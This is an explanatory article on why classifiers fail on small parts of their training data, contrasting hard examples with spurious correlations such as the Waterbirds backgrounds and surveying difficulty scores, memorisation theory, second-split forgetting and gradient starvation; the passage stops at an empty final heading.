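# Hard Examples and Spurious Correlations in Training Data, and the Remedies for Each

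## Two different reasons why a model fails on part of its data

A machine-learning model can be right on nearly all of its data and consistently wrong on one small part of it. Sometimes the examples in that part are hard. For instance, a bird may be too blurred in a photograph for the model to identify it. In other cases the examples are clear, but the model relies on something other than the bird, such as the background, that gave the right answer for almost all of the training data. Both failures produce a small set of examples with high loss, so people easily mistake one for the other.

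### What ordinary training minimises

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and returns a label *y* from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". In a neural network, the output also depends on many adjustable values, the weights *w*. The network assigns a probability to each label and predicts the most probable one. A loss function ℓ measures how bad the prediction is on one example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1, log 2 (about 0.69) when it is one half, and very large when it is near 0.

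Training looks for weights that make the average loss over the *n* training examples small:

average loss(*w*) = (1/*n*) · [ℓ(*y*₁, *f*(*x*₁; *w*)) + … + ℓ(*y*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ; *w*))]

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it is what "ordinary training" means. The tool for it is gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, so the procedure takes a small step the opposite way and repeats. In the stochastic version that nearly everyone uses, each step looks at a small random batch of examples:

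new *w* = old *w* − η · (gradient of the average loss on the batch)

The number η is the learning rate, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Every example has the same weight, 1/*n*, in the average loss. If some kind of example makes up 1% of the data, a model can do badly on all of it and still have a low average loss.

A feature is any property of the input that a model could use to predict the label, such as the shape of a beak, the colour of the water, or the word "never" in a sentence. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of one feature, such as all waterbirds on land. Average accuracy is the fraction of examples that the model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, and it can be far below the average.

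### The Waterbirds example

The standard example comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all others as landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between water and land.

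The smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on improving worst-group accuracy without group labels, lists the size of every group. The sizes add up to the original total and fit the 95% rule.

| Group | Training images | Rule that reads only the background | P ÷ P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right | 1.28 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong | 0.19 |
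| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong | 0.07 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right | 3.67 |

A rule could ignore the bird and answer "waterbird" whenever there is water in the picture. It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images and wrong on the other 240, which are all the images in the two small groups. Its average accuracy would be 95%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Average test accuracy can hide this too. The test images are evenly split, so the rule classifies only 50% of them correctly. But Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the rule's average back to 95%. Anyone who reads only that average would take the rule for a decent bird classifier.

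Trained networks are more accurate than the rule but show the same pattern of errors. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on the test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

The last column of the table sorts the groups in a way that *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) expresses as a formula. The formula divides the frequency of a background within one label by its frequency in the whole dataset. Examples with a ratio above 1 are bias-aligned, meaning that the background points to the right label, and those with a ratio below 1 are bias-conflicting. Water is nearly four times as common behind waterbirds as in the whole training set, while land is about one-fifteenth as common.

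Text data has the same structure. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Sagawa and colleagues note that negation words such as "never" and "nobody" correlate with the label "contradiction" because of artefacts in the crowdsourced training data. Three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

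### Spuriousness belongs to a feature

The training images don't show that the background is the wrong feature to use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), explains that a task is not inherent in the data, because people decide which factor matters when they use the model. Someone who wanted to sort photographs by scenery could train on the same pictures with nearly the same labels, and the bird would then be the wrong feature to use.

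A definition therefore has to mention two distributions, one for training and one for use. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact one. Split the input into two parts, *c* and *s*, and write "*s* ⫫ *y* | *c*" for "*s* is independent of *y* once *c* is known". Then *c* is the core feature and *s* the spurious feature if

- in training, not (*s* ⫫ *y* | *c*), which means P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*) for at least some inputs;
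- in use, *s* ⫫ *y* | *c*, which means P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*).

In the training data, the spurious feature helps predict the label even when the core feature is already known, but in deployment it adds no information beyond the core feature.

Applied strictly, this definition fits Waterbirds only where the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. A sharp picture of a pelican settles the label, so the background adds no information even in training, and the condition on the training data fails. If the bird is small or dim, a lake behind it makes "waterbird" more likely in the training set but not in the evenly split test set. A half-trained network is in much the same position with every bird, since it cannot yet get much information from beaks and feathers.

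Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, avoid the difficulty by conditioning the feature on the label instead of the label on the feature. They call a feature core if its distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and spurious if that distribution changes. Waterbirds fits these definitions because the mix of birds labeled "waterbird" stays roughly the same, while the chance of finding water behind one drops from 95% to 50%. Their everyday example is a model that mistakes a cow on sand for a camel because the camels in its training data were in deserts.

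Some authors use "spurious" more loosely. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated whenever the label's probability given the attribute differs from its overall probability in the training data. By that test, webbed feet are spurious, just as water is. The criterion is useful for listing candidate attributes, and *UNMASK* follows it with a causal analysis of which ones the model relies on, but the criterion cannot show that relying on an attribute will do harm. *Complexity Matters* (2024) concedes that a feature it calls spurious can also be benign and worth learning. For example, camels live in deserts, so sand may be good evidence of a camel for a program that sorts wildlife photographs from the field.

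### Hardness belongs to an example

A grebe far out on a lake and out of focus is hard to make out, but its background is aligned with its label, so a rule that uses only the background classifies the image correctly. A pelican photographed sharply and up close in a bamboo forest is easy to name for anyone who knows pelicans, but a network that relies on backgrounds calls it a landbird. If the makers of the dataset had given every bird a random background, the pelican would no longer be a problem, but the grebe would be just as hard to recognise.

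Hardness is also relative. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* that an example's difficulty can't be defined in isolation, because difficulty scores depend on the rest of the training data, the training algorithm and the model's inductive biases (the leanings that come with its architecture and settings). When they compared two families of image networks of several sizes on a dataset of small photographs, many examples changed significantly in difficulty from one model to another. The grebe might be hard for a small network and easy for a large one, or hard in a dataset with fifty grebes and easy in one with five thousand. Their list of factors does not include the distribution in use, so one can measure hardness from training alone, but the training data alone cannot establish that a feature is spurious.

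Most of the confusion in practice arises because "the rest of the training data" includes the correlation between birds and backgrounds. A network that relies on backgrounds learns the pelican in the bamboo late and with difficulty, so the pelican is a hard example by any score based on loss. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show the effect on Waterbirds. They computed a standard difficulty score, the distance between the network's output probabilities and the correct label, for models trained with and without the backgrounds. The scores changed so much that a common-looking bird can score as harder than an unusual one merely because of its background.

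Their solution is to score the difficulty of the bird and the background separately instead of giving each image a single score. A simplified version of that idea groups images by whether the core feature is easy or hard to recognise and whether the spurious feature points to the right or wrong label.

### Four kinds of example

The images in this table are illustrations put together from the species and backgrounds of Waterbirds.

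| | Spurious feature aligned | Spurious feature conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature easy | A sharp gull over the ocean. Training fits it early, and its loss stays low. | A sharp pelican in a bamboo forest. The network first calls it a landbird, with high loss, and later fits it as an individual case. |
| Core feature hard | A blurred grebe on a lake. The background supplies the answer, so loss is low although the network has learnt little about the bird. | A blurred merganser among broadleaf trees. The bird gives little help and the background misleads; the network tends to fit it last, by memorising it. |

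Early in training, the column matters much more than the row. Networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias, and the background is the simple feature here. In a simplified mathematical model of training, Fazla and Hashemi prove that if the spurious feature is dominant enough, aligned examples at first have an expected loss below log 2, the loss of an even guess, while conflicting examples have an expected loss above it. The strength of the core feature does not change this. At that stage, the gull and the grebe both look easy, and the pelican and the merganser both look hard. Results from Sagawa and colleagues are consistent with this pattern. After one epoch of ordinary training, their networks had 7.1% accuracy on the worst group of *training* images.

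A large network trained for enough epochs fits all its training data. The same researchers' fully trained model classified every training image correctly, including every waterbird on land, but reached only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group of new images. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes how the network fits aligned examples with one general rule and the others through configurations specific to single images. A fixed disturbance of the inputs flips predictions far more often on the individually fitted images than on the aligned ones. So by the end of training the pelican's loss may be as low as the gull's, even though its correct prediction is much less robust.

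The blurred grebe on the lake is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it causes no symptoms as long as birds appear on their usual backgrounds. But it may still do damage by teaching the model to rely on the background, which is the easiest way to reduce the loss when the bird is hard to recognize. Fazla and Hashemi cite earlier work in which even a small number of examples with a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature led a model to rely mainly on the spurious one.

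Many methods do not make these distinctions. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes a common substitute for missing group labels, which is to use the training examples that the model gets wrong. This assumes that a biased model fails where the spurious correlation is absent. But the model can also get an indistinct bird on a barely visible pond wrong, and that example is not bias-conflicting and provides no useful evidence about backgrounds. If a network fits its training data perfectly, there are no misclassified examples to use.

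An engineer who finds high loss on a handful of waterbirds therefore does not know how to fix it. If the birds are blurred, the network needs more or better pictures of such birds, or the capacity to use fainter detail. If the birds are sharp but appear in a forest, the network needs training that breaks the correlation between background and label, and more photographs of waterbirds on lakes would strengthen that correlation.

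## What makes an example hard, and how hardness is scored

Suppose the engineer checks the backgrounds and finds that all the waterbirds with high loss are on water. The correlation between birds and scenery can't explain these errors, so the difficulty lies with the birds and could have several causes.

### Four causes of hardness

An example may be hard because its label is wrong, as when someone labels a picture of a gull "landbird". The input may be ambiguous, like a photograph of a grebe too blurred for a person to identify. The bird may also be rare in the training set, which might contain only one phalarope, a small wader that swims. Few other images then help the network learn what a phalarope looks like, even if the photograph is sharp and the label correct. Or the core feature may be complex, so that the label depends on a subtle combination of bill, feet and plumage. A network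 then needs many examples or a lot of capacity to learn the feature, however common the birds are.

Correcting the label fixes a mislabeled photo of a gull, and adding photos of phalaropes helps when the training set has too few of them, but more data can't sharpen a blurry photo of a grebe.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) gives working definitions of three of these causes. Mislabelled examples are those whose labels the experimenters changed to a random wrong class. Rare examples come from a subpopulation with only a handful of members in the dataset, however large the dataset is. Complex examples come from a subgroup that takes a more complex model or more data to learn than the rest. This last definition is imprecise, but the paper illustrates it with a dataset that mixes handwritten digits with small colour photographs, which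 are the complex examples. For ambiguity, *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) describes unclear photographs and images that resemble both their own class and another.

The causes of hardness can overlap, since a photo of a phalarope can also be out of focus. They can also be divided more finely. For instance, *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) separates near outliers, such as pixelated or noisy versions of ordinary images, from far outliers, which are probably unrelated to the rest of the data.

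### Why hard examples are learned late

Networks tend to fit examples of all these kinds late. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, attribute this to gradient descent averaging the gradients of many examples. Gradients that push a weight the same way add up, while those that push it in different directions cancel or stay weak. An example is easy when its gradient resembles those of many others, because nearly every step then lowers its loss too.

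Their smallest illustration has four training examples and a linear model with six features. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share the sixth. With squared loss, labels of 1 or −1 and all weights starting at zero, each example pushes equally hard on its own weight and on the shared one. The average push is ¼ on each example's own weight and 1 on the shared weight. After one step with learning rate η, the output for each example has moved towards its label by η · (¼ + 1) = 1.25η. Without the shared feature it would have moved by only 0.25η, a fifth as much. A phalarope that looks like no other bird in the training set is close to the case without a shared feature. A mislabelled gull is harder still to fit, because all the other gulls push the shared weights against its label.

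To look for this effect in real data, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs eight times, starting from different random weights and stopping at 50% training accuracy. The networks classified 252,186 images correctly in all eight runs and 248,551 wrongly in all eight. If each image had a 50% chance of being classified correctly in each run, only about 5,000 would have fallen into each group. Chatterjee and Zielinski then trained separately on 500,000 of the easier images and 500,000 of the harder ones, and found that gradients were considerably more aligned within the easier set.

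That is only a correlation, but they also intervened on the mechanism by replacing the average gradient of three small batches with the median for each weight, which removes updates that come from only one batch. On a version of ImageNet in which random noise replaced half the images, ordinary training reached 100% training accuracy. Training with the median stayed below 50%, because the network learned the real images well but not the noise. This is good evidence that networks fit isolated examples through weak gradient directions that few other examples share.

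Chatterjee and Zielinski tested whether hard images also have something in them that slows learning, such as small gradients. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, on one image at a time and counted the steps until the loss fell below 0.05. They used 500 very easy images, which ResNet-50 had classified correctly in all eight runs, and 500 very hard ones, which it had misclassified in all eight. AlexNet also learns the very hard images later when it trains on all of ImageNet. But in the single-image runs, the very hard images took 40.76 steps on average and the very easy ones 43.12, a difference that was not statistically significant.

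They conclude that hardness "only emerges via interaction with other examples in the training set". The experiment shows that hard images aren't slow to fit in isolation. But a network that trains on one image can reach a low loss by giving the same answer to every input, without recognizing the bird. It could fit a blurred grebe as easily as a sharp one. The blur starts to matter when the network must distinguish the grebe from a grouse. That is an interaction with other examples, which fits the theory, but the missing detail is still a property of the photograph.

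Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, also found that easy examples have more similar gradients. In their experiments, networks learned easy and hard examples at the same time, but learned the easy ones faster. Liu, Lin and Jaggi therefore dispute the common view that networks start on the hard examples only after learning the easy ones.

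The two papers also differ on how much a network learns from hard examples. Liu and colleagues trained a network on only the hard part of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and its accuracy on the easy part rose substantially. Training on the easy part did little for accuracy on the hard part. Chatterjee and Zielinski's network, trained on hard ImageNet images, reached 17% accuracy on easy ones, against 71% for a network trained on other easy images. The papers use different datasets and define "hard" differently. One possible explanation is that a network learns less from a hard set full of wrong labels and undecidable pictures than from one full of clear but unusual pictures. This is a guess, because neither experiment separates the causes.

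### The main difficulty scores

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Learning Difficulty of Data*, complain that the field has no agreed definition of difficulty and relies on heuristics. They propose to define it by the complexity of the model that suits an example best. Let *c* be the complexity of a model, let *T* be a random training set, and write *f*(*x*; *T*, *c*) for the resulting prediction. Then

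difficulty(*x*) = the value of *c* that minimises the average of ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*; *T*, *c*)) over training sets *T*

A model too simple misses the pattern, while one too complex varies too much from one training set to the next, so the error falls and then rises as model complexity *c* grows. Zhu and colleagues call the optimal *c* "nearly infeasible" to calculate. In practice, people use scores they can obtain during or after training.

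| Score | What it measures | Hard examples score |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | Number of times the prediction changes from right to wrong during training | high |
| EL2N | Length of the error vector, ‖*p* − *y*‖₂ | high |
| Area under the margin | Average over training of (output for the given label − largest other output) | low or negative |
| Prediction depth | First layer from which the network's answer no longer changes | high |
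| Memorisation score | Chance of a right answer after training with the example − the same chance after training without it | high |

To count forgetting events, let *a*ₜ be 1 if the network classifies the example correctly at check *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the number of times *a*ₜ = 1 and *a*ₜ₊₁ = 0. For the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the score is 1.

EL2N is the expected value of ‖*p* − *y*‖₂, where *p* is the vector of predicted probabilities and *y* has a 1 for the given label and zeros elsewhere. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) gives this definition and credits the score to 2021 work by Paul and colleagues. If there are two classes and the example is labeled as the first, *y* = (1, 0).

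- For the prediction (0.9, 0.1), the error vector is (−0.1, 0.1) and its length is √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14.
- For the prediction (0.2, 0.8), the error vector is (−0.8, 0.8) and its length is √(0.64 + 0.64) ≈ 1.13.

The largest possible EL2N score is √2, or about 1.41. When Kwok and colleagues compared scores, they computed EL2N at epoch 20 of 160. Timing matters because the error vectors all shrink towards zero once the network has fitted its training data.

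The margin can be computed from the logits, which are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities, or from the probabilities themselves. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a paper on image networks in scientific fields, uses the logits, while Kwok and colleagues use the probabilities. With probabilities, the two predictions above have margins of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. When there are two classes, EL2N at any moment equals (1 − margin)/√2 for this probability margin, so the two scores contain the same information and differ only in when they are measured and how they are averaged.

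Prediction depth is based on the lists of numbers that a trained network computes for an image, one at each layer. At each layer, Baldock and colleagues find the 30 training images with the most similar lists and take a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer. A depth of zero means that comparing raw pixels already gives that answer. The definition uses the network's answer instead of the given label, so it also works for unlabelled images. On average, predictions settle later in training for images with greater depth.

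The memorisation score comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. For a training procedure *A*, a dataset *S* and its *i*-th example,

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = P[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, with *h* trained on *S*] − P[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, with *h* trained on *S* without example *i*]

The probabilities come from the randomness of training. If 95 of 100 networks label the phalarope correctly when it is in their training data, but only 10 of 100 do when it is left out, its score is 0.85. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. A sharp photo of a gull scores near zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other gulls.

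Computing exact memorisation scores would mean retraining without each example, which takes far too much compute, so researchers approximate them. For each example, Liu and colleagues train only a randomly chosen part of the network, then compare that part's loss on the example with the loss of the part that never trained on it. EL2N is a substitute that takes even less compute. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* cites a rank correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and memorisation scores.

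### The argument that good models must memorise

Feldman argues that memorising a label is sometimes the best strategy, although the standard theory of overfitting treats it as a failure to learn. His reason is that a single label covers many different kinds of thing. "Waterbird", for example, covers dozens of species, each of which may be swimming, flying, close up or far away. He calls these kinds subpopulations and assumes that a few are common and very many are rare. Under this assumption, a training set will contain some rare subpopulations exactly once.

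If phalaropes make up about 1 in *n* of the pictures the model will be given, fitting the lone phalarope in the training data is likely to help with the others and cut the error by about 1/*n*. If they are far rarer than that, fitting it has almost no benefit but also almost no harm. It is impossible to tell from a single example which case holds, so the best policy is to fit all such examples, including the useless outliers. When the rest of the data doesn't determine an example's label, fitting the example means memorising it.

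Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. In the special case of examples that are the only ones of their kind,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of such examples that the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that this subpopulation appears exactly once among n training examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once.

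Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and *n* = 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the *i*-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/*i*. Then τ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on these subpopulations instead of fitting their examples is right a tenth of the time. It therefore loses about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points of accuracy, in a problem where even the best model has an error of about 15%.

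The result depends on several assumptions. Rare subpopulations must together make up a significant share of the data, because τ is negligible if few subpopulations have frequencies near 1/*n*. The rest of the data must not determine the lone example's label. Fitting one example must also improve predictions for others in its subpopulation. Feldman shows this for linear classifiers in high dimensions when the subpopulations are sufficiently uncorrelated, and considers it likely for neural networks. The given label must also be more likely to be right than any other. If it is more likely by a margin κ, the added error from not fitting the example shrinks to κ times the original.

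A gull labelled "landbird" does not meet the second condition when the training data also contains hundreds of correctly labelled gulls. The model can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the subject, therefore lists a low rate of label noise among the assumptions. The theorem also measures error on the distribution the training data came from, so it gives no guarantee when the model is used on a different mix of examples.

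Feldman points to networks trained with differential privacy, which limits any one example's influence on the model and so prevents it from memorising single labels. On photographs of house numbers, such a network reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same network without privacy. Private training also adds noise, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole gap. In later work summarised in the same paper, he and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory more directly by estimating memorisation scores on standard image datasets and removing the examples with high scores. Accuracy fell significantly. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the network fail on the test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that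 memorising rare examples can help a model handle combinations of rare features.

### Why one score cannot name the cause

Feldman's argument implies that cleaning a dataset by removing highly memorised examples can also remove useful ones. The highly memorised images that he and Zhang inspected were a mixture of mislabelled or outlying pictures and correct but unusual ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, concludes more generally that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare kinds are statistically indistinguishable at training time. A high score shows that the rest of the data does not lead the model to the given label, which can happen because the label is wrong or because the picture shows something rare, such as an uncommon bird.

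Using several hardness scores adds limited information because the scores largely overlap. Kwok and colleagues trained the same small network 40 times on CIFAR-10, computed a range of scores and looked for independent patterns in them. A single component, which weighted every score almost equally, accounted for about 85% of the variation. *Anatomy of a failure* averages several normalised scores into one number, on the grounds that each captures a different aspect of difficulty. The average covers mislabelled, ill-posed, atypical and nonlinear examples, as the paper intends, but cannot distinguish between them.

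Averaging different scores doesn't make the ranking much steadier. When Kwok and colleagues ranked examples by the shared component, the ranks varied about as much between sets of runs as they did for a typical single score. When individual scores were averaged over five runs, a second set of five runs moved the median example's rank by 3 to 10% of the dataset. Ranks varied most for hard examples, which are usually the ones people want to identify.

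*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) found similar instability in retinal scans and bird photographs. It estimated a forgetting rate for each image, and the rates from two runs of the same network had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.59. Between two different architectures, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.19.

Hardness also changes while the model trains. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) generated new images that were hard for a network at its current stage of training. Images of the class "school bus" generated early in training often had odd colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Scores from epoch 5 and epoch 50 may therefore identify different images as hard.

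The hardest examples are not necessarily label errors. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested this on preference data, in which each example records which of two answers from a language model is better. The hardest examples made the trained model worse. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% should have helped if most of those labels were wrong, but the drop in performance remained.

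The history of an example's predictions during training contains more information than their average. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) first examined entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Entropy ignores the given label, and it could not reliably separate a harmless mole labelled "melanoma" from a correctly labelled mole that was hard to classify. The paper then tracked whether each prediction agreed with the given label. Predictions usually agreed throughout training for easy, correctly labelled images, alternated between agreeing and disagreeing for hard, correctly labelled ones, and mostly kept disagreeing for mislabelled ones.

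### Two axes of difficulty

Baldock and colleagues get a second measurement by computing an image's prediction depth both when it is in the training set and when it is held out. They trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, holding out a random tenth of the images each time, and averaged each depth separately for every image across the networks. The held-out depth measures how hard it is to reach an answer without training on the image, while the training depth measures how hard it is to connect the image to others with the same label. Images in the class "bird" illustrate the four extremes, in which each depth is either low or high.

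| | Low depth in training | High depth in training |
|---|---|---|
| Low depth when held out | Easy: small garden birds | Looks like a different class: birds flying against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes |
| High depth when held out | Ambiguous without its label: ostriches | Ambiguous: unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

This division separates some of the causes. A mislabelled image usually belongs in the top right corner, because the network quickly reaches an answer that contradicts the label. A blurred image usually belongs in the bottom right, where the answer varies between runs. But the bottom right also contains the rare kinds, and the top right also contains correctly labelled birds in flight.

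For the 100 images closest to the bottom left corner, the full network was right only 25% of the time, but a vote of similar images after an early layer was right 98% of the time. The later layers evidently turned correct answers into wrong ones. This would be hard to exploit on new images, because placing an image in that corner requires knowing its depth in training, and therefore its label.

### Second-split forgetting

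Maini and colleagues study what happens when a network stops training on an example. They split the training set in half and train a network on the first half until it classifies every example there correctly. They then train it only on the second half, while still testing it on the first. An example's learning time is the earliest epoch in the first stage after which the network always classifies it correctly. Its second-split forgetting time is the earliest epoch in the second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

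They built a separate experiment for each cause:

- For wrong labels, they gave random wrong labels to 10% of CIFAR-10. The network learned many of these examples at the same time as correctly labelled ones, but it forgot them quickly in the second stage. It never forgot a large share of the correctly labelled examples.
- For complexity, they mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits and again added 10% wrong labels. The network learned many of the correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled examples. Their forgetting times were clearly different, because the network tended to retain the photographs.
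- For rarity, they used 20 broad classes with five subclasses each, and gave the subclasses 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 examples. Rarer examples had later learning times, but rarity had little to do with forgetting time.

The rarity experiment is weaker than it looks, because splitting 32 examples into two halves leaves about 16 in the second half, which may be enough for the network to keep recognizing the subclass. Sixteen examples is also far more than the single phalarope. In an artificial dataset whose rare groups had only a handful of members, the network forgot rare examples slowly and never forgot complex ones.

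A proof for linear models explains the order. The second half of the data contains many ordinary gulls with the right label, and training on each of them pushes the prediction for the mislabelled gull towards "waterbird". Nothing in the second half resembles the phalarope, so its prediction drifts only through accumulated noise, and the network eventually misclassifies it. Complex examples stay correctly classified because the second half contains similar examples. The proof assumes that the second half contains no rare or mislabelled examples, but a random half of a real dataset would contain some.

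Maini and colleagues also compared how well different scores find wrong labels. They used AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.973 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of epochs with a right answer | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
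| Average confidence in the given label | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Forgetting events | 0.377 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.998 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

These figures don't support Maini and colleagues' claim that second-split forgetting outperforms the alternatives on every dataset. Average confidence is slightly better on CIFAR-10, and the share of right answers is better on CIFAR-100. The combination of learning and forgetting is best or tied for best in all three columns, which suggests that the two stages provide different information. Forgetting events do worse than guessing on two of the datasets. Maini and colleagues suspect that this is because networks first learn many mislabelled examples so late that there is little time left to forget them.

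Second-split forgetting times were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times. But forgetting times depend on the learning rate in the second stage. If it is very small, the network forgets nothing, and if it is very large, the network may forget everything. The paper also has no controlled experiment for ambiguous inputs.

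Reliance on a spurious feature can also cause early forgetting. Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes. The images it forgot first in the second stage included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. These images had the right labels and belonged to common classes, but the network had learned to rely on the background.

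## How training comes to rely on a spurious feature, and how that reliance is measured

The network that sorted horses from aeroplanes relied on the background even though it had been trained on images of both. Ordinary training favours whichever features lower the average loss fastest, and a patch of blue or green often lowers it faster than the outline of a horse.

### How the background crowds out the bird

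With two classes and cross-entropy loss, each example pushes the network's output towards the right label with a force of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already assigns to that label. The force is 0.05 for an example the network gets right with 95% confidence, and 0.95 for one it gets wrong with the same confidence.

A training set might contain 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, with a background that matches the bird in 950 of them. All 1,000 push the network towards using the bird. The 950 matching images also push it towards using the background, while the other 50 push against that.

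| Stage of training | Force of each aligned image | Force of each conflicting image | Total towards the bird | Total towards the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: even guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 450 |
| The network trusts the background with 95% confidence | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95 | 0 |
| The network has memorised the conflicting images and is 99% sure of every label | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 9 |

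At the start, the two totals are close, so the order of learning depends on how much the output changes when the network adjusts its weights for each feature. This change is usually greater for a large area of water than for the shape of a bill, so the network fits the background first.

As it does so, the loss on the aligned images falls and they push less. The push towards the background reaches zero at 95% confidence, because 950 × 0.05 equals 50 × 0.95. By then the push towards the bird has dropped from 500 to 95, and half of it comes from 50 images.

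The network can still lower the loss on those 50 images by learning to recognise birds, but a large network can also memorise them one at a time. Once it has, those images no longer reduce its reliance on the background, its confidence rises further, and almost no gradient remains for learning to recognise birds. Kumar's finding that networks fit aligned images with one general rule and the others individually is consistent with this memorisation.

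Real networks don't rely entirely on the spurious feature. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained still classified 60% of the worst group correctly, so it had learned something about birds.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In its simplified model, one feature is always present and another is present only some of the time. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one has already lowered the loss.

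Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from the frequency of features to their strength. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i*, and let *z*ⱼ be how much the fully trained network responds to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*z*ⱼ / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

That is, if feature *i* were stronger, the trained network would respond less to feature *j*. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples, so that learning one affects the other. The proof covers two classes, cross-entropy loss and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. Its features are directions computed from the network's gradients, and one of them may correspond to water, or to a mixture of water, sky and feathers.

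In their demonstration, they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift opened a narrow gap so that a vertical line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, although this boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

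Starvation works the same way whether the strong feature is spurious, such as a lake, or relevant, such as a beak, so it isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that it can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature in training is also dominant in use.

### When the network learns the spurious feature first

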